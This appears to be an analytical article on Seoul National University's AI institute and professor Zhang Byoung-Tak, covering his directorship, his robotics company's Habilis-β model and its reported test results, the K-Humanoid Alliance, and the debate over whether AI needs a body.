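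Lee Jae-wook (이재욱), Zhang's successor, thinks South Korea needs "selection and concentration" because it cannot match American and Chinese spending, according to 이 (2026), in *이재욱 서울대 AI연구원장 “반도체 ‘부품국가’ 넘어 AI ‘풀스택’ 체질 전환 이뤄내야” [세계초대석]*, an interview for the newspaper Segye Ilbo. In August 2026, the institute similarly argued that the government should concentrate GPUs, the chips that train AI models, on a medical AI project in Gangwon province, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] 서울대 AI연구원 "강원 의료 AX 성공, GPU 집중 배치 관건"*. Neither argument was about how to organise a university, but the same reasoning applies. A large model needs thousands of GPUs working together, so if a university shared them out among dozens of departments, nobody could train one.

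At Seoul National University, though, the immediate shortage is electricity. 서울신문's *[단독] 고가 GPU 서버 구입하고도 가동 못하는 서울대…4년 뒤에나 전력 증설* (2026) reported in October that the engineering college had received a GPU server worth 95.7 million won but could not run it because the university's power allocation was too small. The university will not get more power until about 2030. Neither a broad institute nor a narrow one would solve this shortage, and the shortage helps explain why NAVER's supercomputer was so valuable to the university.

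There are also good arguments for a single institute. NAVER could negotiate with one body and get ten labs. KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, is building an AI institute, due by the end of 2027, to bring together research now spread across Daejeon and two sites in Seoul. KAIST's plan supports having a hub but does not show that the hub should include textiles and German literature.

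On balance, the breadth of AIIS seems fairly harmless. Professors who keep their own labs and grants lose little by joining, and a few will find a collaborator they would not otherwise have met, as Zhang says he did. The institute's serious work has come from centres with their own subject, leaders and money, such as the one with NAVER. It is much harder to say whether AIIS made the university's AI research better overall, because nobody seems to have compared the professors' work with what they would have done without the institute.

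### The end of the directorship

Zhang was still director in September 2025 and had been replaced by the end of October 2026. ZDNet Korea called him head of the institute in a 9 September 2025 headline that 방's article links to. On 31 October 2026, 방 identified Lee, a professor of computer engineering, as director, and Lee gave his Segye Ilbo interview as director on 1 December.

Zhang probably left the directorship between late 2025 and mid-2026, though the evidence is weak. The institute's people page still listed him first in November 2025, but such pages are often out of date. The page also lists a Jaewook Lee, but he is an industrial engineer and apparently a different person. In June 2026 진 introduced Zhang as a professor and the founder of Tommoro Robotics. This may mean he was no longer director, but the interview was about robots, so the company was the natural thing to mention.

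The Biointelligence Lab's page still listed Zhang as the institute's director in October 2026, but that page is almost certainly out of date, like the lab's web profile. His reason for leaving is unclear. His term may have ended, or he may have wanted more time for the company.

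## Robotics company, humanoid alliance and the case for AI with a body

By June 2026 Zhang held three posts besides his professorship, according to 진: head of a healthcare AI institute at Seoul National University, chair of the K-Humanoid Alliance, and chief executive of Tommoro Robotics (투모로로보틱스), a company he founded. Shin (2026), in *Tomorrow Robotics and Rainbow Robotics Partner on Physical AI Technology*, also named him as the company's chief executive in July, and 박 (2026), in *장병탁 교수 "피지컬 AI는 이제 시작…데이터 팩토리 더 투자해야"*, still called him the alliance's chair in September. 진 is the only source for the healthcare post and gives no start date.

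### Tommoro Robotics and Habilis

Tommoro Robotics describes itself as a spin-out of the Biointelligence Lab. It develops robot foundation models, which are large models trained on varied data and meant to control robots across many tasks. The company was operating by August 2025, but its founding date and investors are unclear because its description of itself includes neither. It appears as "Tomorrow Robotics" in Shin's translated article, but the Korean original, Edaily's *투모로로보틱스, 레인보우로보틱스와 피지컬 AI 기술 협력* (2026), has the correct name.

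The company's products share the name Habilis. The best documented is Habilis-β, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Habilis-β*, a company paper that lists Zhang as an adviser. The model first learned general habits of movement from "play data", in which people steered robots by remote control with no set task, repeatedly grasping and moving objects. It then learned the target job from about ten hours of demonstrations in which the operator repeated the job without a reset. Most robot training data consist of separate attempts that start from a tidy position, so a robot trained on them never sees the mess left by its previous attempts.

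The engineers also sped up the demonstrations where the arm crossed empty space, but left them slow near contact. They compressed the part of the model that generates movements, so it needs two computing steps instead of ten or more and can run on a small computer aboard the robot.

Kang, Park and colleagues argue that in a factory, how long a robot can keep working matters more than whether it succeeds once. They measure tasks per hour and the mean time between interventions, T/K, where T is the length of the run and K is the number of times a person has to step in. In their real-world test, a humanoid made by Rainbow Robotics took one item from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving along a conveyor. Each model had an hour. The main competing model was π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence.

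| Model and training data | Tasks completed | Interventions | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, standard data | 19 | 78 | 46 seconds | 19.6% |
| π0.5, Tommoro's play and repeated-task data | 79 | 38 | 95 seconds | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β, the same data with sped-up demonstrations | 124 | 26 | 137 seconds | 82.7% |

The paper's headline claim of a 6.5-fold gain in productivity comes from comparing the bottom row with the top one. The gain is 1.6-fold over π0.5 trained on Tommoro's own data, but without the sped-up demonstrations. The simulation results better separate the effect of the model from that of the speed-up. Without the speed-up, Habilis-β completed 250.5 tasks an hour, against 207.1 for π0.5 on the same kind of data. With it, Habilis-β completed 572.6, but the time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39. Most of the improvement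 therefore seems to come from the data and how the engineers edited them, with rather little from the model.

The test also covered only one job for one hour, and was run by the company that wants to sell the system. A robot that needs help about every two minutes is not ready to work alone. Kang, Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model generalises poorly, is less accurate than humans and has no sense of touch.

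It is unclear whether the commercial version due in 2026 has appeared. According to the paper, Habilis Console, a platform for collecting demonstrations and training models on them, was due for official release in March 2026. In June, 진 reported that commercial versions of the Console and of Habilis Brain were still to come that year, so either the March release was delayed or the company regards the commercial version as a later step.

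In July the company signed a memorandum of understanding with Rainbow Robotics to build humanoids together. According to Shin, they will first connect the software to the robots, then run field trials, and only then consider renting out robot labour as a service.

### The K-Humanoid Alliance

South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance on 10 April 2025 with about 40 companies and universities, including Rainbow Robotics, LG Electronics, Doosan Robotics and Seoul National University. Wowtale's *‘K-Humanoid Alliance’ Launches to Lead Next-Gen Robotics Revolution* lists the alliance's goals for 2028. The members want a robot foundation model that different manufacturers can share, and a humanoid that weighs under 60 kg, carries at least 20 kg and moves at 2.5 metres per second or faster. They also plan to develop chips and batteries for such robots.

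Reports differ on where the money would come from. The Korea Times' *Korea forms K-Humanoid Alliance* reported that the alliance was expected to attract over 1 trillion won (about $685 million) in investment by 2030, which could include private money. Wowtale reported that the government planned to invest that much, starting with 200 billion won in 2025. Six years at that rate would come to 1.2 trillion won, so Wowtale's version is at least plausible. Both figures describe plans rather than actual government spending.

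Zhang chairs an alliance whose first goal is a shared robot foundation model, and he also runs a company that develops such models and calls itself a core participant in the alliance. Nothing suggests that he has misused his position as chair, and most people qualified to hold it would have some stake in the field. But the public money he requests for robotics would support the market his company works in.

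### Why understanding might need a body

Zhang's remark about ChatGPT playing with words comes from an undated interview with Seoul National University, probably from 2023, and is a judgement on the models of that time. In the interview, he describes ChatGPT as trained on text and AI's visual ability as elementary, which fits the months before OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT in September 2023.

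Zhang argues for giving AI a body with the example of telling a cup from a bucket. A model trained only on text can learn that people drink from cups and carry water in buckets, but it learns this as a relation between words and can explain it only with more words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this in 1990 to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Pictures would let the model sort cups from buckets, but Zhang thinks proper understanding goes beyond sorting and draws on many kinds of experience, including sound. Someone who has used a cup knows how its weight shifts when it is full and what happens if it tips.

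Acting may also teach things that watching cannot, because a learner that acts can try something else and find out what causes what. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs on a carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, pulling the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to avoid a visible drop, but the carried ones did so only after some time moving about freely. Zhang does not cite this experiment in the interview, but it is probably the best evidence for his view. It also fits his interest, since the 1990s, in having machines choose their own training examples.

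Zhang adds that AI can pass South Korea's university entrance exam but has difficulty brewing coffee or cleaning a room, which suggests that knowledge from text is not enough for physical tasks.

### Robots that learn from digital data

The opposing view is that general models trained mostly on digital data can acquire physical skills. People wrote the text and filmed the videos, so the data contains much of what they learned by using their bodies. Many people blind from birth know which colours resemble each other, and they must have learned this largely from how others talk.

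Robotics companies already rely on disembodied learning. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes humanoids in which pre-trained vision and language models interpret the scene and the instruction, while a faster controller moves the joints. Habilis-β, from Zhang's own company, has the same basic design. It starts from a pre-trained vision-language model, so it uses disembodied learning to identify objects such as bins and boxes.

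The approach dates back to at least 2023. As Kang, Park and colleagues recount, Google's RT-2 showed that engineers can adapt a large vision-language model to output robot actions, using what it has already learned about the meanings of things. This counts against the idea that such models only manipulate words, since what the model had learned from words helped a robot act. But Google first had to adapt the model using recordings of robots at work.

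In Tommoro's conveyor test, both versions of π0.5 started from the same published model, but the one trained on Tommoro's play and repeated-task data succeeded more than three times as often. This suggests that such recordings matter a lot, and it supports Zhang's view that AI needs physical experience. It is little evidence of understanding, though, because factory robots have reliably done narrow jobs for decades without being thought to understand them.

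Apple researchers trained a humanoid's controller mostly in a thousand virtual rooms, then tried it in six real rooms it had never seen, according to WATTBA's *Apple-onderzoekers trainen mensachtige robot in duizend virtuele kamers* (2026). It succeeded at individual tasks in 91% of 360 trials. The controller learned by acting, as Zhang says it must, but mostly with a simulated body rather than in the real world. Kim Min-pyo, the head of Doosan Robotics, was more doubtful about simulation at the forum 박 covered in September. He said that physical AI is a separate problem from language models and that simulated data have limits companies still need to overcome. He also said companies will have to make their data because there is no internet of robot movements.

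The evidence supports a weaker claim than Zhang's. Robots need data about acting, but Apple's result suggests that much of it can come from simulated bodies, and their general knowledge can come from the internet. Whether such a machine understands a cup depends on what "understands" means. In Zhang's own examples, such as brewing coffee or fetching a banana from a table, a machine shows understanding by what it does. By that standard, robots that rely on digital knowledge and simulated practice have made some progress toward understanding. If understanding a cup requires having felt one, a robot's success rate at tasks can't show whether it understands.

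Zhang still held his view in June 2026, when he told 진 that AI uses text and a few photographs and leaves out the rest of the senses. Leading models could already process sound and video by then, but his criticism is still fair for touch, and it also applies to Habilis-β.

### What Zhang wants from the government

Zhang sees the United States using its capital to try to own the platform for physical AI, and China using cheap mass production to take over the supply chain. He told 진 that South Korea should answer with humanoids specialised for manufacturing, where it has excellent factories to learn from. He gave the government an A minus for its speed but asked it for more money. He also wants private investors to be bolder. He suggested that Samsung Electronics and Hyundai Motor act as "robot foundries", building robots for start-ups that cannot manufacture their own, as chip foundries do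 with other companies' chips.

At the forum in September, 박 reported, Zhang said that South Korea was thirty years behind in language models and in collecting text and images, but that physical AI was only beginning. He called good action data a bigger bottleneck than models and asked for more investment in "data factories", where robots perform tasks to generate training data.

The Asia Business Daily's *The "K-Moonshot" Project*, a May 2026 report on two other national humanoid projects, supports much of this. It ranks South Korea behind the United States and China and puts the two projects' combined government funding at about 135 billion won. Zhang told 진 that one start-up from Stanford, with about 13 students, had raised 600 billion won in its first round, more than four times that combined funding. One of the Korean projects plans a data factory that would eventually run more than 100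 robots at once, and the project's head said that deploying robots there to collect data costs a tremendous amount. He would receive some of any extra money, and Zhang might too.

Zhang told 진 that the contest is now about software, not hardware, but others in the industry dispute his priorities. Eom Yun-seol, who runs the robot maker AeiROBOT, told 진 in July that hardware is the bottleneck, because humanoids need much cheaper parts. Zhang and Eom each emphasized what their own company sells. Choi Hong-seop of Maum AI told 진 in June that the same model does not move two different robots in the same way, so the body and the AI have to develop together. The work of Tommoro's engineers lends Choi some support. They built a data-collection device that carries the customer's actual gripper, because even small differences between grippers caused errors that built up over a long run.

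The case for specialised factory robots looks stronger than the case for giving them legs. In *배달하던 로봇이 물건도 집는다*, 설 (2026) describes how the Korean company Neubility put a humanoid upper body on wheels, which are cheaper and steadier than legs on a flat factory floor. But 설 notes that nobody has yet shown how much the robot would save a customer.

Factory workers may also resist humanoids. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union called them "job encroachment" and vowed to block them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Atlas Stalled by Labor Union... Optimus Already Deployed*. Hyundai is one of the two companies Zhang wants as a foundry. It could still build robots for others, but robots would meet this resistance in the factories where he sees South Korea's advantage.

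### Humans and AI evolving together

In his interview with Seoul National University, Zhang responded to such worries by saying that people will adapt. He said that it would not be easy to speed up the evolution of AI, so "humans and AI will evolve together", a process he called co-evolution. He said people who exclude AI will fall behind, while mature people will use it as a tool and move to more valuable work. He also expected more surprises, even as AI becomes ordinary.

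In biology, co-evolution is two species shaping each other over generations, as flowers and bees have. Human genes change far too slowly for that, so Zhang presumably means people will change their skills and habits. That can work if AI develops slowly enough for them to keep up, so his premise about its speed matters. By June 2026 he was telling 진 that AI had advanced far more in the past ten years than in the sixty before. If so, people may have much less time to adapt than the word "co-evolution" suggests. And a car worker whose job goes to a robot may not be the person who gets the more valuable work.

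The university's interview does not cover accidents, misuse or regulation. Shin reports that, under their agreement, Tommoro and Rainbow Robotics will assess the robots' safety, fault tolerance, speed and reliability in field trials.
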